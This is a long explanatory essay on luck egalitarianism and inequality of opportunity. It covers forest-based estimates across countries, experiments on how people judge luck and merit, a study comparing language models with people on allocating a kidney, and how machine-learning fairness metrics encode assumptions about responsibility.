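Researchers usually read their estimates as lower bounds, because no survey records every circumstance. The effects of the missing ones are counted in the differences within types, together with the effects of effort. If a survey asks about parents' jobs but not about childhood illness, the income people lose to childhood illness will mostly look like a result of effort.

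However, calling the estimate a "lower bound" assumes Roemer's view rather than Dworkin's about the child from a home without books. The measure attributes the type's whole shortfall to circumstances, so someone who agrees with Dworkin could think the estimate too high.

Estimates can also be too high because the average incomes of small groups differ by chance. If the survey recorded only eye colour, and Iris and Leo happened to have brown eyes while Jonah and Kate had blue ones, the two groups would average 3.5 and 2.5, and eye colour would seem to account for 7% of the inequality. With enough questions, each of the four would be the only member of their type, so the type's average would equal that person's income and circumstances would seem to explain all the inequality.

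*The roots of inequality* (Brunori, Hufe and Mahler, 2023) points out that ten circumstances with three possible values each make 59,049 types. In a survey of 5,000 people, most of these types would be empty and many of the others would contain only one person. Researchers have therefore had to leave out or combine some circumstances, and their estimates depended partly on which ones they chose.

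### Letting the data choose the types

Brunori and colleagues use regression trees to make these decisions. The algorithm starts with everyone in one group, tests whether each circumstance is related to income, and picks the one with the strongest statistical evidence. If that evidence is strong enough, it splits the group in two where the difference is clearest, for example between people whose fathers finished secondary school and everyone else. It repeats this within each new group until no circumstance passes the test, and the final groups are the types.

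The test has to be strict to exclude chance differences like the one in eye colour. Brunori and colleagues allow a split only if a relationship as strong as the one observed would appear by chance less than 1% of the time, after correcting for the number of circumstances tested.

A single tree can change a lot if a few survey respondents are replaced by others. It may also leave out a useful circumstance because it has already split the group by a closely related one. A random forest reduces both problems by averaging the predictions of many trees. Brunori and colleagues grow 200 trees, each from a random selection of about 60% of the sample, and choose each split from a random subset of the circumstances.

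They tested the method on a 2011 survey of 31 European countries, which asked people about their parents' education and jobs, who lived with them at age 14 and whether the family owned its home. In each country, they fitted several methods to two thirds of the sample and used them to predict the incomes of the other third. Forests were the most accurate. A standard regression's errors were 7.8% larger on average, and it estimated more inequality of opportunity than forests did in 21 of the 31 countries. Its estimates for Sweden and the Netherlands were about the same as for Germany and France, while the forest estimates were much lower for Sweden and the Netherlands.

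Forests can't account for circumstances that are missing from the data. When Brunori and colleagues tested forests on simulated incomes, where the right answer was known, the estimates tended to be too low in small samples because the algorithm missed real differences between groups.

### Estimates for 72 countries

Ferreira, Peragine and colleagues (2026), in *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility*, applied forests to 196 household surveys from 72 countries, which have about two thirds of the world's population. They looked for seven circumstances: sex, ethnicity, area of birth, and the education and occupation of each parent. A survey had to cover at least five of these and have complete answers from at least 1,500 people. For most countries they used household income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size and age. For 16 countries, most of them African, they had to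 use spending instead.

They prefer to measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same income and approaches one when one person has all of it. The table gives their latest estimates for eight countries, all based on income.

| Country and year | Total inequality (Gini) | Share predicted by circumstances (Gini) | Share predicted by circumstances (mean log deviation) |
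|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2017 | 0.610 | 76.7% | 52.1% |
| Brazil, 2014 | 0.488 | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| India, 2012 | 0.527 | 53.0% | 23.7% |
| China, 2018 | 0.497 | 44.1% | 16.6% |
| Belgium, 2019 | 0.243 | 42.9% | 18.0% |
| United States, 2014 | 0.395 | 41.6% | 15.2% |
| Germany, 2019 | 0.279 | 31.3% | 8.9% |
| Denmark, 2019 | 0.268 | 26.9% | 5.6% |

Ferreira and colleagues have since updated the database. Version 2026.11.12 still covers 72 countries and now includes estimates of mobility between generations.

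The last two columns use the same people and the same types, but the American share is 41.6% with the Gini and 15.2% with the mean log deviation. Halving every gap between people halves the Gini but cuts the mean log deviation by roughly three quarters. The gaps between type averages are smaller than the gaps between individuals, so they make up a smaller share of inequality under the mean log deviation than under the Gini.

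Gini shares also don't add up to 100%. Among Iris, Jonah, Kate and Leo, circumstances account for 75% of the Gini. If we group the four by effort instead, effort accounts for 50%. With the mean log deviation, the shares are 71% and 29%, which do add up to 100%. So the 41.6% figure doesn't mean that the other 58.4% of American inequality comes from effort.

The share of inequality that circumstances predict doesn't measure how much inequality there is. The share is slightly larger in Belgium than in the United States, but Belgian incomes are much more equal. If everyone had the average income of their type, the Gini would be 0.104 in Belgium and 0.164 in the United States. A country could even lower its share by making incomes within each type more unequal, so a lower share isn't necessarily progress.

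Comparisons between countries also depend on what their surveys record. The Brazilian survey distinguishes 27 areas of birth, while the Belgian one only records whether someone was born in Belgium, elsewhere in the European Union or outside it. Ferreira and colleagues think their method greatly reduces this problem, because the algorithm combines categories that make no difference to income. But it can't recover distinctions the survey didn't record, so if people from one part of Belgium have worse prospects than people from another, the estimate will miss some of that difference.

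Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Denmark had one of the highest shares in Europe in 2005, but by 2011 its share had fallen to 18.9%, the lowest in the database. Most Danes who were adults in 2019 were already adults in 2005, so changes in childhood can't explain much of the fall. Circumstances may have become less important for the same people's incomes, or some of the change may be sampling error.

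Circumstances tend to predict a larger *share* of inequality in countries where incomes are more unequal. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that causation runs both ways, because income gaps between parents give their children unequal opportunities, which lead to new income gaps when the children grow up. The World Bank's *What is the Global Database on Intergenerational Mobility (GDIM)* reports a similar pattern across 87 economies, using only the relationship between fathers' and sons' incomes.

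### How much should unequal opportunity count?

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how to weigh unequal opportunities against average prosperity. In the formula that Wienand and colleagues use, this depends on a single number, θ (theta). They first average the logarithms of the incomes in each type to get the type's prospects, U. If q is the type's share of the population, society's score is

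−(1/θ) × ln(sum over types of q × e^(−θU)).

When θ is zero, the score is the average of U across the population. As θ grows without limit, only the worst-off type matters. The table applies this to Iris, Jonah, Kate and Leo. The last column shows the income that would produce the same score if everyone had it.

| θ | Weight on Iris and Jonah's type | Equivalent equal income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.45 |
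| 1 | 75% | 2.12 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.90 |
| No limit | 100% | 1.41 |

Suppose the alternative is a society in which all four people earn 2. Someone with a θ of 1 would prefer the unequal society and someone with a θ of 2 would prefer the equal one, even if they agreed on every fact about both.

Using logarithms also makes the gap between Iris and Jonah lower the score, even though the gap results only from effort. A government might want to narrow that gap because an extra unit of income matters more to Iris than to Jonah. But this reason is about welfare, and a luck egalitarian who thinks the gap is fair doesn't have to accept it as a reason of justice.

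Wienand and colleagues used the formula to compare Americans born in different decades, with parental income as the only circumstance. Among people born in the 1940s, those whose parents earned 10% more earned about 2% more themselves. For people born in the 1980s, the figure was about 4.4%. The 1940s generation had the highest score and the 1980s generation the lowest at every value of θ. The ranking of the three generations in between depended on θ. The 1960s generation ranked above the 1950s generation when θ was low and below it when θ was high, because the two had almost the same average prospects but parental income mattered more for people born in the 1960s.

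The 1940s generation's lead is less secure than this suggests. The samples are small, so statistical uncertainty is considerable at low values of θ. Adjusting for household size also makes the ranking less clear, because later generations live in smaller households and their incomes support fewer people.

Among the 50 largest American commuting zones (areas where people live and work), rankings depended even more on θ. Only Boston, Jacksonville and New Orleans kept the same rank for all values between 0 and 2. Bridgeport ranked 7th and Los Angeles 39th by average prospects, but Los Angeles ranked higher than Bridgeport when only children from the poorest families counted. When Wienand and colleagues allowed every value of θ, no zone had a fixed rank, and the average zone could occupy any of about 18 positions.

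### What a share means for one person

The estimates are good evidence against the claim that a country's inequality merely reflects people's choices. If circumstances had no influence on income, the average incomes of large types would differ only by chance. In South Africa, a few circumstances predict more than half of the inequality on either measure, and ethnicity contributes the most.

A low figure is weaker evidence that opportunities are equal, since the survey may have missed circumstances that matter. The figures also don't show what would happen if a government changed one circumstance. In the United States, the father's education contributes the most to the estimate, but educated fathers also tend to have more money and live in better neighbourhoods. Sending every father to college might therefore reduce inequality by much less than the figure suggests.

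The London School of Economics' page about the database, *Global Estimates of Opportunity and Mobility (GEOM)*, describes the share as approximating "unfair inequality". Even if that is right for a country, it doesn't follow that the same share of each person's disadvantage is unfair. Circumstances account for 71% of the inequality among Iris, Jonah, Kate and Leo, but not for 71% of anyone's shortfall. Jonah earns 1 less than the average of 3, while his type averages 1.5 less, so his circumstances seem to have cost him more than his entire shortfall, and his effort seems to have made up part of the loss.

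Even this calculation assumes that only effort differs within a type. Suppose two women were born in the same town, have the same ethnicity, and had parents with the same education and jobs. Both now earn 15,000, one because she became too ill to work full time and the other because she chose to work two days a week so she could paint. The measure gives the same result for both, but a luck egalitarian would say that only the first is unfairly worse off. Telling them apart requires knowing why each earns so little, and the surveys behind these estimates were designed to describe populations rather than explain individual incomes.

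## Do people and language models judge inequalities this way?

Experimenters can find out which inequalities people consider unfair by creating an income gap, telling people exactly what caused it and letting them reduce it.

In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026, but the answers date from 2018, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*.

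Each participant decided how to divide real money between two workers from an online labour platform. One worker was due to receive 6 dollars and the other nothing, according to *Fairness across the world* (2020), an early presentation of the study. In one version a lottery had picked the winner, and in another the more productive worker had won. A third version also used a lottery, but half of any money that participants took from the winner was lost instead of going to the other worker. To make the workers equal, participants had to take 4 dollars from the winner, which left each worker with 2.

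In *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026), participants left 85% more inequality when the gap came from merit than when it came from luck. Inequality averaged 0.366 for luck and 0.678 for merit, on a scale where 0 is an equal split and 1 means one worker has everything. These averages are equivalent to splitting the 6 dollars into $4.10 and $1.90 in the luck version, and into $5.03 and $0.97 in the merit version. When redistribution destroyed half the money, participants left only 14% more inequality than in the ordinary luck version.

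People therefore cared much more about the reason for the gap than about the cost of closing it. But *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) points out that the experiment can't show how a real tax would affect work or investment.

### Three views of fairness

*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes meritocratic, libertarian and egalitarian views. The table also gives the worldwide shares that Rutar reports from the later study. The shares total 101% because of rounding.

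| View | Gap due to luck | Gap due to merit | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meritocratic | Unfair | Fair | 37% |
| Libertarian | Fair | Fair | 37% |
| Egalitarian | Unfair | Unfair | 27% |

These shares explain most of the averages. If the 37% who are libertarians left the whole gap in the luck version and everyone else closed it, the average would be 0.37, almost exactly the 0.366 that Rutar reports. The average therefore mostly reflects a disagreement between people who would leave the gap alone and people who would remove it. It doesn't mean that a typical person wants to split 6 dollars into 4.10 and 1.90.

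About 64% of people reject inequalities due to luck, and about 74% accept inequalities due to merit, but only 37% hold the meritocratic view, which combines both.

The mix of views also varies a lot between countries. Rutar reports that the meritocratic share was largest in Canada (70%), Australia (68%) and Italy (65%), and the libertarian share was largest in China (71%), Vietnam (64%) and Uganda (63%). People in Norway accepted the least inequality due to luck, and people in China accepted the most.

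It isn't clear why these judgments vary between countries. In idw's *Luck or merit?* (2026), a press release from the University of Zurich, Almås says that merit-based views are most common in democracies that are richer, more equal and more individualistic. She plans to study whether religion matters too. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?*, an article from the Norwegian School of Economics, suggests another influence. It describes research in which adults in Shanghai were more tolerant than Norwegians of inequality between children, and more convinced that children should learn that life is not always fair. Adults who leave an inequality in place to teach this lesson may still think it is unfair.

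### Meritocrats and luck egalitarians

The meritocratic view resembles luck egalitarianism, but a luck egalitarian objects to gaps that come from inborn talent. The more productive worker may have tried harder or may have been born with quicker hands, so a luck egalitarian might split the money equally in the merit version too. She would then make the same decision as someone who rejects all inequality.

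The experiment therefore can't show how many people are luck egalitarians. It does show that a large minority treats luck and merit differently, and that a similar number would let the lottery winner keep everything. Like Nozick, the second group may think that someone can be entitled to what luck brings.

Even people who share a view of fairness can disagree about policy, because they disagree about where real-world incomes come from. Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden discuss this problem in a comment for *Nature Human Behaviour*, which is described in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026). If one meritocrat thinks a banker worked for a large house, and another thinks rich parents paid for the education that made it possible, they will probably vote differently on inheritance tax.

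In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) found that people's fairness views in experimental games were associated with large differences in their support for taxes and transfers in the United States and five European countries. Beliefs about how much merit explains income predicted this support strongly among meritocrats and less strongly among other people. This makes sense, because egalitarians want to close income gaps whatever caused them.

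Almås and colleagues report that people worldwide tend to believe luck plays a greater role than merit in creating inequality. A government seeking support for redistribution could therefore appeal to meritocrats who already think luck explains most inequality, and might not need to persuade anyone that inequality caused by luck is unfair.

### Gambles that people chose

The workers in these experiments had no choice about the lottery. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied people who had chosen whether to take a risk, which is closer to Dworkin's option luck.

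Many participants cared only about whether people had started with the same opportunities, so they let the results stand. But most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished between inequalities caused by luck among people who had taken the same risk and inequalities caused by different choices. This was true both of people dividing their own money and of impartial outsiders.

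The last distinction fits Knight's cases well. Lucky and Unlucky took the same gamble, so their outcomes differ only because of luck, while the inventor and her cautious twin made different choices. Still, people who would share the winnings between Lucky and Unlucky need not accept Knight's whole theory. They may feel sorry for Unlucky, or want to insure people against large losses.

People are also less generous in some settings. In *The fairness of inequality due to risk and effort choices*, Sterba (2022) combined a choice about effort with a choice about risk, and found that people mostly saw the resulting inequality as fair. Neither experiment shows clear popular support for Dworkin's view or Knight's.

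### Do people correct for unequal conditions?

Luck egalitarians who agree with Roemer also want to know what lay behind a person's effort. Andre (*Shallow Meritocracy*, 2023) tested whether other people do. He hired American workers to find email addresses online, and a lottery set each worker's pay at 50 cents or 10 cents per task. Workers who knew they would get 50 cents completed 16.8 tasks on average, while those who knew they would get 10 cents completed 5.0.

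Andre then asked 653 other Americans to divide the joint earnings of a well-paid worker and a badly paid one. He told about half of them that the workers had known their rates before starting. He told the rest that the workers had known only the lottery's odds until they finished, so the low rate couldn't have discouraged anyone. Someone who corrects for discouraging conditions should therefore give the badly paid worker more, for the same number of tasks, when the workers knew their rates in advance.

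Participants did not give the badly paid worker more when he had known his rate. He received an average of 43.6% of the money when he had known it and 44.1% when he had not. Without redistribution he would have received 31.9%, so participants made up for some of the bad luck of a low rate, but they ignored its effect on how hard he worked. Andre's estimate is precise enough to rule out even 1 percentage point of extra compensation for that effect.

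The choice of rule makes a large difference to what two typical workers receive. If each completes the average number of tasks for his pay rate, one earns $8.40 and the other $0.50. Splitting the $8.90 total in proportion to the tasks each completed gives them about $6.86 and $2.04. Roemer would compare each worker with others on the same rate, conclude that the two had made roughly equal effort, and want them to end up equal. If only money is counted, that means $4.45 each.

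The first division has something in its favor. A task takes about two minutes, so the badly paid worker stopped roughly 24 minutes earlier and had that time for himself. An equal split would pay him as much as someone who worked more than three times as long. But he can reply that few people would work another 24 minutes for 10 cents a task, and that the other worker never faced that choice.

Participants understood that pay affects effort. They guessed that the higher rate would make people complete 3.46 times as many tasks, and the true figure was 3.33. Andre also told a separate group about the effect and showed them comments from discouraged workers, but that group still gave the badly paid worker only 43.5%.

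Participants did change their decisions when they learned what that particular worker would have done at the higher rate. If he would have worked more, they gave him more on average. Andre estimates that 28% of people want to reward the effort workers would have made under the same conditions, while 40% want to reward actual effort even when they know what the workers would have done. Another 16% never redistribute and 15% always split the money equally.

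The 28% would accept a complaint like Adam's, that he would have worked as hard as Beatrice in her position, while the 40% would side with Beatrice, who did the work. But outside the laboratory nobody knows for certain what Adam would have done, so even people who accept his complaint in principle may give him nothing.

A lottery is a fair way to assign pay rates, and Andre found that people's views depend partly on whether unequal conditions arose fairly. But he saw a similar pattern when the conditions arose unfairly. In one story, a Black employee doesn't work hard for a promotion that his racist boss would never give him. About 81% of respondents called the employee's circumstances unfair, yet 96% considered the unequal outcome fair. In a similar story about someone who grew up in poverty and made little effort, the figures were 73% and 82%.

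A luck egalitarian should find these answers troubling. If the employee had no chance of promotion, his decision not to try can't explain why he didn't get it, because he would have missed out anyway.

### Two patients and one kidney

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) compared people with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on another case of chosen risk. Patients and doctors already consult these models about health, so it matters how their answers treat people who contributed to their own illness.

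The researchers tested 12 models from five companies. They ran seven of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, making 19 configurations. The scenarios and human answers came from an earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues.

In each scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and the one who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour. Patient B drank heavily, smoked, abused drugs or ate badly, depending on the scenario, and this may have contributed to the illness. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated Patient B's responsibility for this behaviour at 4.42 and the models at 4.43.

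The question in a second set of scenarios was who should get the kidney. Patient B had now given up the behaviour, was unlikely to relapse and could expect to live as long as Patient A after the operation. This removes the usual medical reasons for preferring Patient A and leaves responsibility as the only reason.

People chose Patient A 67.6% of the time and Patient B 3.2% of the time, and otherwise wanted to decide at random. Reasoning models chose Patient A in 9.4% of their answers, and other models in 24.7%. Across all configurations, the models wanted to decide at random in about 83% of their answers. They also rated deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. Since 4 was neutral, people were on average undecided about whether this was unfair, even though most chose Patient A.

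### What the patients knew

In some scenarios, both patients knew about the risk to their kidneys when they chose how to live. In others, neither knew or could easily have found out. The table shows how this changed the models' answers, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Models' answers | Both patients knew | Neither could easily have known |
|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for the behaviour | 6.38 | 3.87 |
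| Patient B is responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| It is Patient B's own fault not to get the kidney | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Deciding by behaviour would be unfair | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Choose Patient A | 24.2% | 7.5% |

People's average ratings hardly changed. The largest difference between any two conditions was 0.61, on the question about fault, and people's choices of patient changed only slightly. When neither patient knew about the danger, Patient A avoided it by chance rather than by being more careful than Patient B.

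Luck egalitarians would say that ignorance matters, because a risk someone had no reason to foresee is closer to brute luck. The models' answers fit the theory better than people's do on this point. But when both patients knew the risk, luck egalitarians who let responsibility affect priority would agree with the people who chose Patient A.

When patients had been wrongly told that the behaviour was safe, the models' ratings were close to those for patients who could not have known the risk. It made little difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI system.

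### Why did the models choose at random?

Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning or explanations of five model configurations to check whether the models had failed to connect responsibility with the choice of patient. In 279 cases, a model had rated Patient B as highly responsible but still chosen at random. In 97% of these, the text referred to Patient B's responsibility and gave fairness or equal treatment as the reason for setting it aside.

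This is a coherent position. Anderson also thinks people can be responsible for an illness without losing their claim to treatment. A luck egalitarian could agree with the models for a different reason, if she thinks death is too severe a consequence for smoking.

But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Companies use human ratings to train models away from answers that look discriminatory, which might make the models favour a random choice. Hosseini and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, since the models also rated the alternative as unfair. But the same training could have taught them to call it unfair, so this isn't a strong argument.

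When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Changing the wording of the random option made less difference. Five models chose it 79% of the time when it was called "decide randomly" and 74% when it was called "flip a coin".

Some models don't fit the pattern. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human answers overall but chose Patient B about 20% of the time, far more often than people did. The newest models in the study came out in April 2026, so later models may answer differently.

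Hosseini and colleagues warn that partial agreement could mislead a doctor. If a model's answer matches the doctor's view that a patient is responsible for her illness, the doctor may expect the model to rank her lower on the waiting list and be surprised when it recommends a lottery. They describe this difference between models and people without claiming that people are right.

### Does it matter how many people agree?

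A principle isn't right just because most people accept it. Most people in Canada think gaps due to luck are unfair, while most people in China would leave them in place, so if there is one correct answer, the majority in at least one of these countries is wrong.

Popular views can still count as evidence. Philosophers often support a principle by describing a case and expecting readers to share their reaction. If most people react differently, philosophers can't defend the principle just by calling it common sense. They need an argument that would also make sense to someone who doesn't share their reaction. The Chinese results pose this problem for luck egalitarians who think it is obvious that nobody should profit from a lottery they did nothing to win.

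People's judgments are better evidence when they know the relevant facts and have thought about them. In Andre's first result, almost nobody corrected for the effect of low pay, but many people did once they knew what a worker would have done at the higher rate. The first result is weak evidence that people reject Roemer's principle, because it partly reflected missing information. The decisions of the 40% who knew the alternative and still rewarded actual effort are better evidence against him.

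Public opinion matters more directly to what a government should do. Roemer leaves it to each society to decide which circumstances people are not responsible for, so surveys could help a government draw up the list. Even if it is fair to compensate people for discouraging conditions, a scheme that most voters see as a reward for laziness may not last long. That would be a reason to choose a different policy, such as improving the conditions, but it would not show that the voters are right.

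Agreement between language models is much weaker evidence than agreement between people, because the models were trained on similar text in similar ways. A single model also tends to repeat itself, so ten conversations with it are not equivalent to ten independent opinions. On most questions, a typical configuration gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time.

Language models aren't a reliable guide to human opinion either. Some researchers use them in place of survey respondents, and Hosseini and colleagues asked the models to answer as participants in a study. Using those answers in place of people's would have given almost exactly the right result on responsibility for harmful behaviour. But it would have suggested that most people want a lottery for the kidney, when about two thirds chose Patient A.

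## Can a fairness metric for predictive models express the distinction?

Lenders, employers and courts use statistical models to make decisions about individuals, usually by predicting what each person will do. Computer scientists have proposed fairness metrics, which are statistical conditions that a model must meet across groups, such as men and women, to count as fair. The common metrics aren't defined in terms of choice or luck, so a luck egalitarian who wants to use one has to add her own account of what people are responsible for.

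### Three metrics and 200 applicants

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for the same loan. If the lender approved everyone, 60 from group A and 40 from group B would repay.

*Statistical parity* requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. *Equalised odds* requires it to approve the same share of each group's repayers, and also the same share of each group's defaulters. *Predictive value parity* requires the two groups' approved applicants to be equally likely to repay, and their refused applicants to be equally likely to default if given the loan.

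If 60% of one group of loan applicants and 40% of another would repay, a lender with a perfect model would approve exactly those applicants. Its decisions meet equalised odds, because it approves every repayer and no defaulter in either group. They also meet predictive value parity, because every approved applicant repays and every refused one would have defaulted if approved. But they fail statistical parity, because the two groups have different approval rates.

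Now suppose the lender ranks the applicants within each group by how likely they are to repay, and approves the top half of each. This makes the approval rates equal, but the lender refuses 10 people from group A who would have repaid and accepts 10 from group B who will not repay, so its decisions fail the other two metrics.

Real models also make mistakes. The table adds two imperfect ones, and each cell gives the figure for group A first.

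| Rule | Approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approved applicants who repay | Refused applicants who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 60%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Top half of each group | 50%, 50% | 83%, 100% | 0%, 17% | 100%, 80% | 80%, 100% |
| Imperfect model with equalised odds | 56%, 44% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 86%, 73% | 73%, 86% |
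| Imperfect model with predictive value parity | 60%, 20% | 80%, 40% | 30%, 7% | 80%, 80% | 70%, 70% |

No imperfect model can meet both equalised odds and predictive value parity here. The odds that an approved applicant repays equal the ratio of repayers to defaulters in her group times the ratio of repayers' to defaulters' approval rates. For the first imperfect model, this gives (60/40) × (80/20) = 6 in group A and (40/60) × (80/20) ≈ 2.7 in group B. Equalised odds requires the second ratio to be the same in both groups, so the results differ because the groups repay at different rates.

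### What must the lender believe?

A perfectly accurate model may still be unfair. Suppose people in group B default more often because employers pay them less for the same work. The model then correctly predicts the effects of discrimination, and the lender refuses people loans because of their bad brute luck. A luck egalitarian could call this lending rule fair only if they believed that applicants are responsible for whether they repay, or at least that they had equally good opportunities to become people who do.

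She could call the top-half rule fair only if she believed that circumstances explain the whole gap between the groups. Under the rule, the lender refuses someone ranked 55th from the top of group A, who would repay, and accepts someone ranked 45th in group B, who would default. The rule compares people the way Roemer compares smokers of different types, and it raises the same worry about excusing people for too much.

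If circumstances explain only half of the gap, neither rule is right. Both rules also ignore circumstances that vary within a group, such as childhood poverty.

A loan also doesn't benefit everyone who gets one. The 10 people in group B who default may end up with debts and a worse credit record, so equal approval rates could leave some of them worse off than if they had been refused.

### Turning metrics into claims about responsibility

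Hoda Heidari and three co-authors tried to make such beliefs explicit in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. They first divide the facts about a person into a set she is not accountable for, such as race, gender and perhaps her postcode, and a set she is accountable for, which in a hiring decision might be education and experience. Like Roemer, they leave it to society to decide which facts belong in each set.

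The metric compares what a person receives, *a*, with what she should receive given only what she is responsible for, *d*. The difference, *u* = *a* − *d*, is the advantage or disadvantage the model gives her. A fair model should give people who are equally responsible the same prospects of *u*, whatever their race or gender.

Equalised odds follows if we assume that applicants are fully responsible for whether they would repay. Repayment and approval each count as 1, and default and refusal each count as 0. A repayer who is refused a loan then has *u* = 0 − 1 = −1, and a defaulter who gets one has *u* = 1 − 0 = 1. Under equalised odds, repayers in both groups have the same chance of *u* = −1, and defaulters in both groups have the same chance of *u* = 1. The table shows the assumptions behind this and three other metrics.

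| Metric | What a person should receive | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same as everyone else | The decision |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | The model's error about her |
| Equalised odds | Whatever matches her actual behaviour | The decision |
| Predictive value parity | Whatever matches the prediction about her | The actual outcome |

Heidari and colleagues think equal accuracy has a basic ethical flaw because it doesn't distinguish errors that help people from errors that harm them. For example, the top-half rule is equally accurate for both groups because it makes 10 mistakes in each, but it wrongly denies loans to 10 people in group A and wrongly grants loans to 10 people in group B.

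They also warn against assuming that people are responsible for their actual behaviour, because that behaviour may reflect past injustice. They see the conflict between equalised odds and predictive value parity as one between two beliefs about responsibility. Usually at most one of these beliefs is acceptable in a given setting, so a lender need not regret failing the metric that rests on the other.

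The assumptions behind predictive value parity look odd for a loan, since they treat the applicant as responsible for the prediction. They make more sense in the article's example of drunk driving. The law holds drunk drivers responsible for the risk they create, and whether a particular driver crashes is largely luck. In another example, an online course uses records of how each student has worked to predict whether they would pass a difficult oral exam. Students who fail have to wait a year to retake it. Among students told they will probably pass, those from two different ethnic groups should be equally likely to pass.

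### Alice, Bob, Anna and Ben

Heidari and colleagues distinguish two standards for comparing people's effort. The one they call Rawlsian compares absolute amounts of effort, while the one they call luck egalitarian follows Roemer in comparing people's ranks within their type.

In their example, years of education count as effort and gender counts as a circumstance. Alice and Bob each have 5 years, Anna has 3 and Ben has 7. Under the Rawlsian standard, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects. Under the luck egalitarian standard, Alice and Ben should have the same prospects, because each has the most education within their gender. Bob may therefore get a worse job than Alice, even though they have the same amount of education.

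Bob could object that he loses out only because Ben stayed in education longer, much like the steelworker who gets less help because his colleagues quit smoking. Luck egalitarians don't have to accept Roemer's way of measuring effort, so calling the second standard "luck egalitarian" is an overstatement.

### Does predictive value parity match Roemer's rule?

The article presents predictive value parity as a version of Roemer's rule. Because a yes-or-no prediction puts people into only two classes, the proof gives one rank to everyone with a positive prediction and another to everyone with a negative one, then compares people with the same prediction. But rank means a person's position in her own group, so people with the same prediction have the same rank only if the model makes positive predictions for the same share of each group.

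The imperfect model with predictive value parity is a counterexample. It approves the top 60% of group A and the top 20% of group B. If two people each rank above 60% of their own group, the lender approves the one from group A and refuses the one from group B. Roemer's rule requires them to have the same prospects. But predictive value parity doesn't compare them, because it compares approved applicants only with other approved applicants, and refused applicants only with other refused applicants.

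For predictive value parity, the article measures advantage as the outcome minus the prediction. The person from group A has a 20% chance of −1 (she defaults after the model predicts she will repay) and no chance of 1. The person from group B has a 30% chance of 1 and no chance of −1. The model therefore breaks the rule even though it meets the metric. The same mismatch affects everyone between the 40th and 80th centiles, or two fifths of each group.

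The lender can't solve this by approving the same share of each group. If it did, and repayment rates among approved and refused applicants were the same in both groups, the groups' overall repayment rates would also be equal, but they are 60% and 40%. Predictive value parity can therefore match Roemer's rule only if the model is perfect or the groups repay equally often.

The top-half rule is much closer to Roemer's view, because people at the same rank get the same decision. It also meets statistical parity, but statistical parity alone isn't enough, since a lender could meet it by approving the top half of group A and the bottom half of group B.

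### An experiment with invented benefits

Heidari and colleagues also propose a new measure based on Roemer's work. They average the advantage that members of each group get from a model and, within a limit on prediction errors, choose the model that gives the worst-off group the highest average.

They tested this on 1,994 American communities, using a linear regression to predict each community's violent crime rate. They rescaled the rates to run from 0 to 1, with higher numbers meaning less crime, and compared communities where most residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian with the rest. They also trained models with an existing method that evens out overprediction and underprediction between groups.

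The existing method quickly reduced the differences in error between groups to zero, but the worst-off group did very badly in average utility. With the new method, both utility and the differences in error rose as the researchers allowed larger errors. They conclude that using a metric whose moral assumptions don't hold can have "devastating consequences" for disadvantaged people.

This result depends on formulas for utility that the researchers say they made up for illustration. If *y* is a community's actual score and *p* its predicted score, the formulas are

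mostly white communities: 1 + 0.5*py* − 0.5*p*

other communities: 1 + 3*py* + 2*p* − *y*.

Suppose the actual score is 0.5 and the predicted score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The utility of a mostly white community falls by 0.025, and that of another community rises by 0.35. Under these formulas, a method designed to raise the worst-off group's utility is strongly pushed towards favourable predictions about communities with few white residents. The experiment shows that equal errors can lead to unequal welfare, but it gives no evidence about how crime predictions affect actual neighbourhoods.

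The new measure also moves away from the distinction between choice and luck. It compares the groups' averages, not people who made equal effort, so economists would call it an *ex ante* measure. A group could have a high average because the model gives favorable results to its least careful members and unfavorable ones to its most careful.

### Deciding first what would be just

Two of the four authors later defended a simpler principle. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, ask what would justify giving one person more than another in a particular setting. It might be need, responsibility or desert. People who are equal in that respect should then have the same expected benefit, whichever socially important group they belong to. If *J* is the justification, *G* the group and *U* the benefit, the condition is

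E(*U* | *G* = *g*, *J* = *j*) = E(*U* | *G* = *g′*, *J* = *j*)

for every pair of groups and every value of *J*. The principle does not use ranks, so it avoids the error about predictive value parity.

In their example of why predictive value parity may not be enough, a grader marks papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. Every paper deserves either an A or a B. The grader gives an A to 3 of the Buddhists and 300 of the Muslims, and a B to everyone else. In both groups, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who deserved an A received one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who deserved one.

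The principle supports equalised odds when the decision itself grants the benefit and a person's actual condition justifies receiving it. Suppose a city gives money to children who would otherwise leave school early. If only those children should receive it, then among the children who would leave, the chance of getting it should be the same for every race, and likewise among those who would stay.

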